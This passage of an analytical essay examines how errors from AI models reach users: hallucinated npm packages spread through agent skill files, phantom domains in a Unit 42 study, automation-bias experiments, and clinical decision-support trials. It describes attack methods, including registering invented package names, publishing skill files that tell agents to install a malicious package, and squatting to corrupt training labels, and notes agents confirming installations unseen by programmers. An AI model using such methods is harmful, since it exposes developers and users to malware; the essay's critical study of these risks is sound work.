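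The origin of react-codeshift is clearer. A language model apparently merged the names of two real tools for updating JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In October 2025, a public code collection gained 47 AI-written "skills", text files of instructions that AI agents load to do a task. At least two of them included an instruction to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. About a hundred people's copies of the collection kept one of these files in its original place, one user copied it into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated it into Japanese. By January 2026, the name was in 237 repositories. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes finding the name and registering the package before an attacker could.

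The name spread because people copied files that all traced back to a single upload. The error is therefore as correlated as one a model repeats to thousands of users, but it persists for a different reason. A better model would not have corrected the copies already in circulation. Anyone can search for the name, but each owner has to fix their own files.

The package received about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to scanners and to servers that copy the registry, and then between one and four a day for the next five days. Downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero, so Eriksen concludes that agents were following the instructions. That is plausible, but download counts do not identify who made the requests, five days is a short period, and Eriksen's employer, Aikido, sells protection against such attacks. The package was harmless and caused no losses.

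An agent can also remove a chance to catch the mistake. When someone runs a package that isn't installed, npm's tool asks for confirmation before installing it. A programmer who has never heard of react-codeshift could stop there and look it up. An agent with permission to install software can confirm the installation itself, and the programmer may never see the name.

### Phantom domains

A phantom domain is a web domain that language models invent and that an attacker has registered or could register. The largest study of them is *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 used AI agents to write 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, then ran them on two models at three levels of randomness. The models produced 2.1 million distinct web addresses. Threat-detection systems flagged 13,229 of them (0.61%) as malicious,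 mostly for distributing malware. Another 37% led nowhere, and Unit 42 derived about 250,000 unregistered domains from these.

New domains are useful to criminals because many web filters depend on reputation. These filters block a site after someone has reported it or linked it to an earlier attack, and a newly registered domain has no such history. Ordinary phishers benefit from this too, but they must send emails or buy advertisements to attract victims. When a chatbot supplies the address in answer to a question, the user has gone looking for it and has less reason to be suspicious.

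The study's large totals are weak evidence of what ordinary users see. The prompts deliberately exploited models' known weaknesses, such as the tendency to accept a false premise. One asked for the administrative dashboard for a postal marketplace's campaigns, and a model could supply an address even if no such dashboard existed. Both models were small, inexpensive versions released in April and June 2025. For one, 45% of the addresses led nowhere, compared with 28% for the other. Palo Alto Networks also has an interest in the result, since the article recommends its web-filtering products.

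The figure of 250,000 unregistered domains is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's own breakdown. Only 10.8% of the dead addresses, about 87,630, were on unregistered domains. The rest were invented pages or subdomains on existing domains. Each address contains one domain, so 87,630 addresses cannot contain 250,000 domains. The categories may be looser than their descriptions, because in one case the models invented a subdomain of an unregistered domain. Even the smaller number would give attackers many domains to register.

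Unit 42 then watched for registrations and reported that attackers took some of the domains 18 to 51 days after the models had produced them. It described six cases:

| Organisation imitated | Time from prediction to registration | What the site did |
|---|---|---|
| National postal service | 51 days | Offered a malicious Android app |
| Sports betting company | 45 days | Collected login details |
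| Second betting company | 40 days | Same scheme, same operator |
| Regional European bank | 35 days | Domain registered again; no attack described |
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | Collected payment and identity details |
| Commercial bank in the UAE | Registered 11 months before the prediction | Collected company login details |

These are real fraudulent sites, apart from the unexplained European one. None of the cases traces a victim to a chatbot's answer, so they show that models can name domains that criminals also use, but not that anyone lost money by visiting a site a model had named.

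### How often somebody takes an invented name

An accident let Churilov test whether attackers seek out lists of invented names. Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket on April 29, 2026. The next day, the list became public by mistake, and it stayed public until November 7. Churilov had never published the other invented names, so a rush by attackers should have led to more registrations among the names on the list.

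There was no visible rush to register the published names. Within about six months, somebody had registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each. In the main comparison, which matched published names with similar names that four of the five models had invented, the counts were 0 of 87 and 2 of 101. This is weak evidence that publication is safe. With groups this small, the test could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if it reached about 10.5%. The archive that contained the list also had just 20 downloads, so attackers may never have seen it.

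Only one of the 25 registrations is known to have contained malware, and npm removed it. The published name led to an empty package, and another was a placeholder whose owner described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22, some of which may belong to ordinary developers who wanted a sensible name. As a share of names, the chance of a trap (q in the earlier formula) was therefore between 0.04%, counting only the known malware, and 1.1%, counting every registration.

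The most valuable names fared no worse than the others, although an attacker who had run the same search would have known to take them first. Registry rules may explain part of this, since they prevent attackers from registering some of the shared names. Attackers may also have easier ways to make money.

Churilov also found that at least 23 of the package names the models recommended had hosted malware before the tests began. The registries had removed the malware, and npm had put harmless placeholders under 13 of the names. The models still recommended these names, so a name can remain attractive to attackers long after the registry has dealt with the first attack.

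The evidence supports a moderate level of concern. Models regularly invent package names, the same names recur, and people and software install packages that exist only because someone registered an invented name. Yet the two famous cases were harmless demonstrations, and the one registration that Churilov linked to malware has no known victims. Such a low count is inconsistent with attackers exploiting models' mistakes on a large scale.

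### Whether the attackers used a model

Unit 42 interprets its cases as evidence that criminals are already exploiting domain names that models invent. A simpler explanation is that people and models produce similar names. Someone who wants to imitate a bank might add "business" or "login" to its name, as fraudsters did long before chatbots, and models learn from text full of such names. A list of many thousands of likely domains will therefore include some that criminals later register, even if no criminal asks a model for ideas.

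The UAE case fits this explanation better than Unit 42's. The attacker registered the domain on April 1, 2025, the month the first of the two tested models came out and two months before the second, so the attacker is unlikely to have got the name from either. It could have come from an earlier model or from an ordinary guess. Unit 42 itself says that human adversaries and AI systems reached the same name independently in this case.

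In the postal marketplace case, the attacker did use AI. Unit 42 recovered files and session logs showing that an AI coding assistant had helped build the phishing kit, which copied the real shop and sent stolen details to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram. But Unit 42 reports nothing in those logs about choosing the domain, so its conclusion that the attacker and the researchers arrived at the name by the same mechanism goes beyond this evidence. The attacker may have thought of the name themselves and used AI only to write the code.

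The interval of 18 to 51 days also doesn't measure how quickly attackers react, because it starts on the day Unit 42 ran its prompts. Both models had been available since the previous year and could have produced the same domain at any time. If Unit 42 had run the prompts in January, the interval for the same registrations would have been several months.

A fair test would compare how often criminals register two sets of equally natural domains, one that models often produce and one that they rarely do. A higher rate in the first set would suggest that attackers consult models or watch where models send people, while similar rates would suggest that they do not need to. Unit 42 reports no such comparison, and it does not say how many of the domains it watched ended up with innocent owners. Churilov's 1% also lacks a baseline, since nobody has measured how often people register plausible package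 names that no model invents. If criminals registered a name as arbitrary as a model's blend of two unrelated products, that would be stronger evidence, because they would be unlikely to choose it by coincidence.

How an attacker chose a domain makes no difference to the user who gets it from a chatbot. A fraudster who thought of the name unaided still receives the visitors the model sends, and may not know why they come. Defenders can also use models to predict fraudulent domains without knowing how attackers choose them, as Unit 42 did when it detected the registration of a domain imitating the postal marketplace on the day it happened. The attacker's method matters more for forecasting. If criminals choose names as they always have, models send more visitors to fraudulent sites that would exist anyway, but if criminals search models for names, the number of these sites should grow as more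 people rely on the models' answers.

### When the attacker causes the mistake

An attacker who plants content, as the BBC journalist did harmlessly, has more control than a squatter, who has to use the names that models happen to produce. The attacker chooses the falsehood and can include their own phone number or shop on the planted page. But investigators can find that page, ask its host to remove it and sometimes identify its author. They may have no such evidence for an invented package name, which may not have appeared on any page before a model produced it.

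Measures that reduce a model's inventions can make it easier for attackers to plant false information. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, giving models retrieved information about packages cut the share of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%. But a model that relies on retrieved text can also repeat whatever a fraudster has put there. The risk depends on who can write to the source. A list that a registry's staff maintain is much harder to corrupt than the open web.

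Squatting can also turn into planting. Churilov describes a training method that discourages a model from inventing packages by using the registry to label each name as real or invented. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, it gets labeled as real, and the training treats the mistake as a correct answer. The attacker then helps keep an error in the next version that the model first made unprompted. An attacker could also plant a mistake more directly through skill files. Nobody seems to have planted react-codeshift on purpose, but someone could register a malicious package and then publish a useful-looking skill file that tells agents to install it.

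## Why people accept a machine's wrong answer

An attacker who registers an invented name profits only if somebody accepts it. Psychologists began studying this kind of acceptance, called automation bias, in aircraft cockpits, where computers were taking over navigation and engine monitoring. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually after it has worked well for a while. Either can lead a pilot to shut down a healthy engine because a computer recommends it (a commission error) or to miss a failing engine because no alarm sounded (an omission error).

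### The cockpit experiments

In 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani had pilots deal with an engine fire in a flight simulator. An electronic checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, although other instruments contradicted it. About 75% of the pilots using it shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, describes a more controlled test. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was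 imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students who never had an aid. (Skitka's discussion puts the first group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but the averages imply 59%, the figure in the 1999 article.) Students with the aid also followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions, though the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted every one. Yet they made fewer mistakes overall, about 11 in 100 instead of 16, because the aid helped so much with ordinary events. As in the earlier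 arithmetic, the intermediary left the user better off despite weaker checking.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, but the second student also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, and a more attentive partner might have helped. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or telling students that they must check, also made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors.

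### Failing to look

A student who followed a wrong instruction might have ignored the gauges, or might have read them and believed the aid instead. To find out which, Skitka gave 200 other students imaginary emergencies in which the two sources clearly conflicted. In one, a flight computer reported that engine 1 was on fire while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students learned how often each source was right and chose which engine to shut down. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The averages for scenarios set in an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so the students had no general preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, most chose the more reliable source.

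Skitka concludes that the students in the flight task had not looked at the gauges. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on hypothetical choices that students made with no other task to distract them. In the aircraft scenario, some students also leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, a difference the averages don't show.

The scenarios pointed to another possible cause of commission errors, a preference for action. When one source recommended doing something and the other indicated that all was well, students tended to side with the one that recommended action. In the nuclear scenario, the average score was 0.36 when the computer indicated a need for shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Automated aids usually tell people to act, while a normal gauge reading implies that they should do nothing, so this preference may account for some apparent deference to machines.

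*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, traces both complacency and automation bias to attention. An operator with several tasks has to divide attention among them. A system that has been working well seems to need little of it, so the operator looks at it less often, or looks without taking in what the display shows. As long as the system keeps working, this has no consequences, which encourages the operator to look even less. When the system fails, the operator misses an event it did not flag or follows an instruction that the other instruments contradict.

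Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, which supports this account. People who have only the automated system to watch usually notice its failures. Complacency also affects experts, and practice alone does not eliminate it. The account explains the students' behaviour well because their joystick task never paused, but it explains less about someone using a chatbot who has time to check its answers.

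### Effort, deference and responsibility

Checking takes effort, and an intermediary lets people avoid it. But the students who had the aid in Skitka's study did not report that the task was easier or that they had tried less hard, and they steered no better than students without it. If not reading the gauges saved them effort, there was no other sign of it. The saving is more obvious when checking means opening a second program, phoning a pharmacy or reading a long document.

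People may also accept a machine's wrong answer because they defer to a source that seems better than they are. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. As a group, however, the students underrated the aid. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who estimated that it failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka describes this result as if confidence in the aid had protected people, but the students were asked how often the aid failed, so a higher estimate meant less confidence. Attentiveness may also explain the link, since attentive students may have both noticed more failures and made fewer errors.

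An intermediary can also seem to share the responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. The correlations with errors for this belief and for the belief in greater accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.66, in a sample of only 39. Similarly, in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. Careful pilots may already feel responsible, and an employer can't necessarily create that feeling by telling people they are responsible.

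These causes can also combine. A busy person who thinks an assistant is better informed has less reason to check its answers and less effort to spare for checking. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" encourages people to overlook this variety of causes. The term suggests that the user's attitude is at fault, so people may respond with more training or stricter procedures, which do not address all the causes.

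### How people catch their own mistakes

Intermediaries are a special problem only if people are better at catching their own mistakes. Whether they are depends on the kind of mistake. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason classifies errors by what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, as when a doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams writes 5. In a lapse, the person forgets to do something. In a planning mistake, the person does what they intended but the plan is wrong, as when a doctor uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney disease.

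Abigail Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) analysed a diary collection of nearly 600 errors and found three broad ways people notice them. They may notice the action itself, for example by feeling a finger hit the wrong key, or the outcome, such as a strange word on the screen. Or something may stop them from going further, as when the wrong key will not turn in a lock. Sellen calls this a limiting function.

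People need an idea of the right action or outcome to notice a wrong one. *Prospective issues for error detection*, by Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, also puts intention at the centre of how people handle errors. A limiting function, such as a lock that stops anyone with the wrong key, works whatever the person believes. The failed installation of a package that does not exist is another limiting function, but an attacker can remove it by registering the package's name.

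Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, found few slips in aviation incident reports. Most of the errors were lapses and planning mistakes, and in most of those cases air traffic control had to intervene. Alexander infers that slips are rare in the reports because pilots notice and correct them before they become serious enough to report. The reports can't confirm this, since they leave out errors that pilots corrected quietly.

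### Whether adopted errors are harder to catch

The case for thinking that people catch fewer adopted errors than own errors has four premises:

1. To notice a wrong answer, a person needs something to compare it with, such as an intention, prior knowledge or an expected result.
2. People who make an own error usually have this.
3. People who ask an intermediary usually lack it, since they asked because they did not know the answer.
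4. They could look for independent evidence, but having an intermediary makes them less likely to look.

The most secure of these claims is that a comparison is needed, although a limiting function can replace it. Skitka's first experiment supports the claim that people look less, at least when they are busy and have a monitoring task. The claim about people's own errors is true of someone who types "Carpi" but means Capri. It is much less true of planning mistakes, because someone who has misread a map compares the road with their mistaken idea of the route and may find that the two match.

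*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) gives the most direct reason to doubt the conclusion. The researchers asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. They then showed each person the same problems with an answer and argument from "another participant", and let them change their own answer. For one problem, the researchers presented the person's own answer and argument as somebody else's, and told the person that they had originally given a different answer. About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier.

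People were also better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they did not recognize the arguments as their own. They rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones. In a second experiment, with 174 people, the figures were 69% and 43%. People in that experiment had first given a quick answer and then had to justify it. At that stage, when they knew the answer was theirs, those who later failed to recognize their arguments changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones, so justifying their answers did not help them tell which were wrong.

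If people judged a chatbot's answers in this way, they would catch more errors taken from the chatbot than errors of their own. But the participants believed both that the argument came from someone else and that they had reached a different conclusion themselves. A person who did nothing would keep that conclusion and so reject the argument. This inertia can't explain why participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, but disagreement can. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier research in which people examined an argument closely when they disagreed with its conclusion and superficially when they agreed.

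Most people who ask for directions or a phone number have no answer of their own to defend. They are less able to spot a wrong answer than these participants, who had solved the problem, thought they held a rival answer and could read the reasons for the other one. Someone who works out an answer before asking is much closer to the participants' position. The argument that users catch fewer of an intermediary's mistakes than their own is therefore strong when their own mistake would have been a slip, and when they ask without a view of their own, but weak when they would have made a planning mistake and become attached to it.

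Repeatedly accepting wrong answers can also damage the knowledge a user needs to check later ones. Vicente et al. (2025) had 86 medical students classify simulated tissue samples for an invented disease. One group received advice from a simulated AI system that was systematically wrong about one type of sample and right about the others. These students made more errors on that type than the control group, both with the advice and after the researchers removed it. By then the students were making the mistake on their own, so another wrong answer of the same kind would have agreed with what they believed.

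### Whether a human adviser would do the same harm

People also accept wrong answers from other people. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026), replying to a clinical trial of AI advice, argue that wrong advice from a human colleague does the same harm. Comparing wrong advice with no advice shows only that wrong advice misleads people, so testing their claim requires giving some people a wrong answer from a machine and others the same answer from a person.

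Skitka's report concludes that automation bias is unique to automated settings, but in the first experiment the students without the aid had no helper of any kind. A human lookout who announced 94% of the events might have made them as inattentive as the students with the aid. This is plausible because, in a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

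A study of teachers directly compared responses to AI and human recommendations, and its results count partly against Zwaan and colleagues. According to PsyPost, experts were significantly more likely to accept an unfairly harsh decision if they thought it came from an AI system instead of a colleague. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a summary of what appears to be the same study, reports that teachers saw a piece of work with a recommended grade of 5 out of 10. The recommendation was harsh for some teachers, whose piece deserved an 8, and lenient for others, whose piece deserved a 2. Half of the teachers believed the recommendation came from a colleague and half believed it came from an algorithm.

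When the recommended grade was harsh, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the correct one if the recommendation was labelled as an algorithm's rather than a colleague's. If a colleague's advice left grades one mark too low on average, the same advice from an algorithm would leave them 1.22 marks too low. When the recommended grade was lenient, the label made no measurable difference. The label's effect was modest even for harsh recommendations, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same result for a medical diagnosis or a map.

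The label may matter less when an adviser gives reasons. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations. A phone number or grade given without an argument leaves the user with little to judge except the source.

Zwaan and colleagues address how a person responds to one piece of advice. Even if people responded the same way to advice from a model and from a colleague, a widely used model could do more harm, because many more people receive its mistakes.

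### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Some experiments suggest that people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose either a statistical model or a human to make forecasts that their payment depended on. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

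Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses 160 pounds, is advised 180 and settles on 170 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave the same number more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

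The two findings are compatible because the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who turned against the model had seen it make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants generally had no such record to judge. Logg and colleagues also found that people preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgement rather than another person's. Professionals with forecasting experience gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

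The task and the description of the adviser can also change the preference. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for those that seemed objective. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who Is the Expert?*, reconciled several conflicting results by looking at how the experiments had described the advisers. People tended to follow whichever adviser seemed more expert, human or algorithm.

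Aversion does little to stop people accepting a machine's errors, because it usually starts only after they have seen a mistake. A forecaster learns the right answer when the event happens, but someone who receives an invented citation or an outdated dose may never learn that it was wrong, and keeps the favourable impression that the fluent answer created. When aversion does occur, it can make people reject right answers along with wrong ones, because it reduces their reliance on the machine without improving their ability to tell the two apart.

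### Bias or reasonable reliance

Accepting a source that is usually right can be sensible, even though it guarantees an occasional mistake. In Skitka's first experiment, a student who always obeyed the aid without checking the gauges would have responded correctly to 88 of the 100 events. Students without the aid averaged 84, and students with it averaged 89, only one more than if they had always obeyed it. Calling their reliance a bias requires showing that they should have checked more. Checking the gauges took attention from the joystick task, and the experiment did not define how much each task mattered.

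A check is worthwhile if the loss it prevents on average exceeds its cost. Suppose an intermediary is wrong 6% of the time, and a check that always exposes the mistake costs 10 cents' worth of effort. If a mistake costs $1, checking saves an average of 6 cents, so it isn't worthwhile. If a mistake costs $10, checking saves an average of 60 cents, so it is. Relying on the intermediary without checking is therefore reasonable in the first case but not in the second.

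An experiment could therefore separate bias from reasonable reliance by varying the error rate, the stakes and the effort of checking, and seeing whether people adjust how much they check. It would need to include right answers as well as wrong ones, because if every answer is wrong, even sensible reliance looks like a failure and a participant who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Skitka's aircraft scenario comes closest in one respect, because students knew how reliable each source was and generally chose the better one. But they did not have to decide whether to look for the second source, and the flight experiments suggest that people go wrong at that step.

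A sensible shortcut can explain why a pilot does not check an instrument, but not why a pilot would check it, see that it contradicts the computer and follow the computer anyway. It also does not explain why pilots in a study by Mosier and colleagues were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had been absent. This looks more like bias, although the false memories may have formed afterwards, when the pilots had to explain their decisions, and played no part in those decisions.

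*What is wrong with automation bias* (2026) raises an ethical objection that does not depend on this distinction. It argues that deferring to automation interferes with operators' ability to act autonomously and with their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. This objection could apply even if deferring produced the most accurate decisions. A patient might reasonably want a doctor who thinks about the case, but might also prefer the more accurate answer if the two conflicted.

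Which remedy is likely to work depends on why people skip a check. If checking takes more effort than it saves, making it easier will probably get people to do it, while telling them to be more careful would only waste their time. People who skip easy and clearly worthwhile checks may instead need fewer competing tasks or a sign that a particular answer may be wrong.

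## Errors in medical decision support

Doctors are better placed than most users to catch an intermediary's mistake because they have years of training, can examine the patient and know that a wrong answer may hurt someone. Researchers have measured how often doctors decide correctly with no advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Those three rates are enough to estimate how often a system must be right to do more good than harm.

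### Heart tracings, mammograms and prescriptions

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, and many machines print a suggested diagnosis beside the trace. The software sometimes reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke, in a patient who does not have it. Doctors often treat the condition with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause dangerous bleeding.

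*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined computer readings of ECGs from primary care in a Swedish region. The software reported atrial fibrillation or flutter, a related rhythm, in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them (9%). Doctors left 36 of those mistakes uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants inappropriately. In the earlier formula, e was 9% and c was at most 60%. These were ordinary mistakes by software in daily use, but the study counted only positive readings, so it excludes patients whose atrial fibrillation the software missed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites another ECG study, in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the false diagnoses.

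In mammography, the main worry has been the omission error. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist may look less carefully at the unmarked areas and miss a cancer there. The magazine Patient Care reported on a study of cancers that came to light within a year. Among the cancers the software marked, radiologists found 82.7% without its help and 83.1% with it. Among the cancers it left unmarked, they found 37.4% without its help and 30.1% with it.

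An average over all mammograms can hide cases where a computer aid makes decisions worse. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) argue in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* that the usual ways of assessing computer aids may miss this harm. They developed a method for detecting it and applied the method to 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms both with and without computer support.

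*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, describes a small eye-tracking experiment that found a steeper drop. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured omission and commission errors together. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe listed medicines for nine imaginary patients. Exactly one medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients, warned about the dangerous medicine for another three, and warned about a safe medicine instead for the last three.

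| Student's error | No alerts | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them in a drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself. Most still followed the false alert. The students had no second task like Skitka's joystick, and neither an interruption nor a longer list of medicines significantly changed how often false alerts misled them. Competition for attention therefore can't fully explain automation bias.

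Each false alert came with a missing one, so the experiment can't show how much harm either would do alone. A student who had just dealt with a false alert may have assumed the software had found the problem on that list.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

Students might be easier to mislead than specialists. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. Each read 50 mammograms, accompanied by a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all right, so that the radiologists would find the product credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated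 correctly:

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The three groups were within three points of each other when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could conclude that experience hardly mattered.

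Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people looking for aneurysms, or bulging arteries, in brain scans. On scans where the AI marked a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The results may differ from those for mammograms because an aneurysm mark points to one spot that an expert can inspect, while a BI-RADS category sums up a judgement about the mammogram. A few unusually careful experts could also explain the difference.

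Wrong advice from a person may do damage similar to that done by wrong advice from an AI system. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. This supports the argument by Zwaan and colleagues about human advisers.

### Physicians using a language model

Checking a language model's diagnosis can take much the same reasoning as making one, so a physician may not be able to tell when to accept it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let a randomly chosen group use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

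These physicians made little use of a source that outperformed them, which suggests under-reliance. Goh and colleagues proposed that the physicians might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of over-reliance on a language model, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians could see the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors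 in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors. The adjusted estimate of the difference is 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given planted errors.

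These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was twice the overall loss, about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after.

Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group working without the model. The comparison group had ChatGPT's unaltered advice on the same three cases, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of better advice.

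*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) covers a system's own mistakes rather than planted ones. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o, on cases chosen for their difficulty. In 140 randomly assigned consultations, a copilot transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. The doctor then submitted up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the doctor's list included the correct diagnosis 74.6% of the time with the copilot and 62.3% without it.

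The copilot's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations, or 38%. When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In the other 47, the wrong suggestion was hidden from the doctors, and their first diagnosis matched it in 19 (40%).

The doctors who matched a hidden suggestion had independently made the same error as the copilot. Many of those who matched a visible suggestion would probably have made the error without seeing it. Counting every match as an adopted error would therefore make the copilot's influence look more than three times as large as the difference between the groups. The adjusted difference was 17 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the trial suggests over-reliance but does not establish it.

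When the copilot's suggestion was right, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) if they could not. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement by roughly 17 points whether it was right or wrong, so there is little sign that the doctors could tell which ones to follow. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot.

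The copilot seemed to help most with the hardest cases, and doctors did nearly 8 points worse with it on the easiest quarter of cases. It also seemed to help the weakest doctors but not the strongest. These patterns may partly reflect chance, because Cusacovich and colleagues classified cases and doctors by the results without the copilot. A case that doctors happened to do badly on when working alone counted as hard, so an ordinary result with the copilot looked like a large improvement. Lucky results without the copilot would likewise make a case look easy and the copilot look harmful. The researchers treat these patterns as hypotheses for later studies.

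### Break-even reliability

A system helps overall if the gains from its right answers outweigh the losses from its wrong ones. Let a₀ be a doctor's accuracy without the system, a₁ their accuracy when its advice is right, and a₂ their accuracy when its advice is wrong. If the system is right with probability p, the doctor's accuracy with it is

pa₁ + (1 − p)a₂.

This is higher than a₀ when

p > (a₀ − a₂)/(a₁ − a₂).

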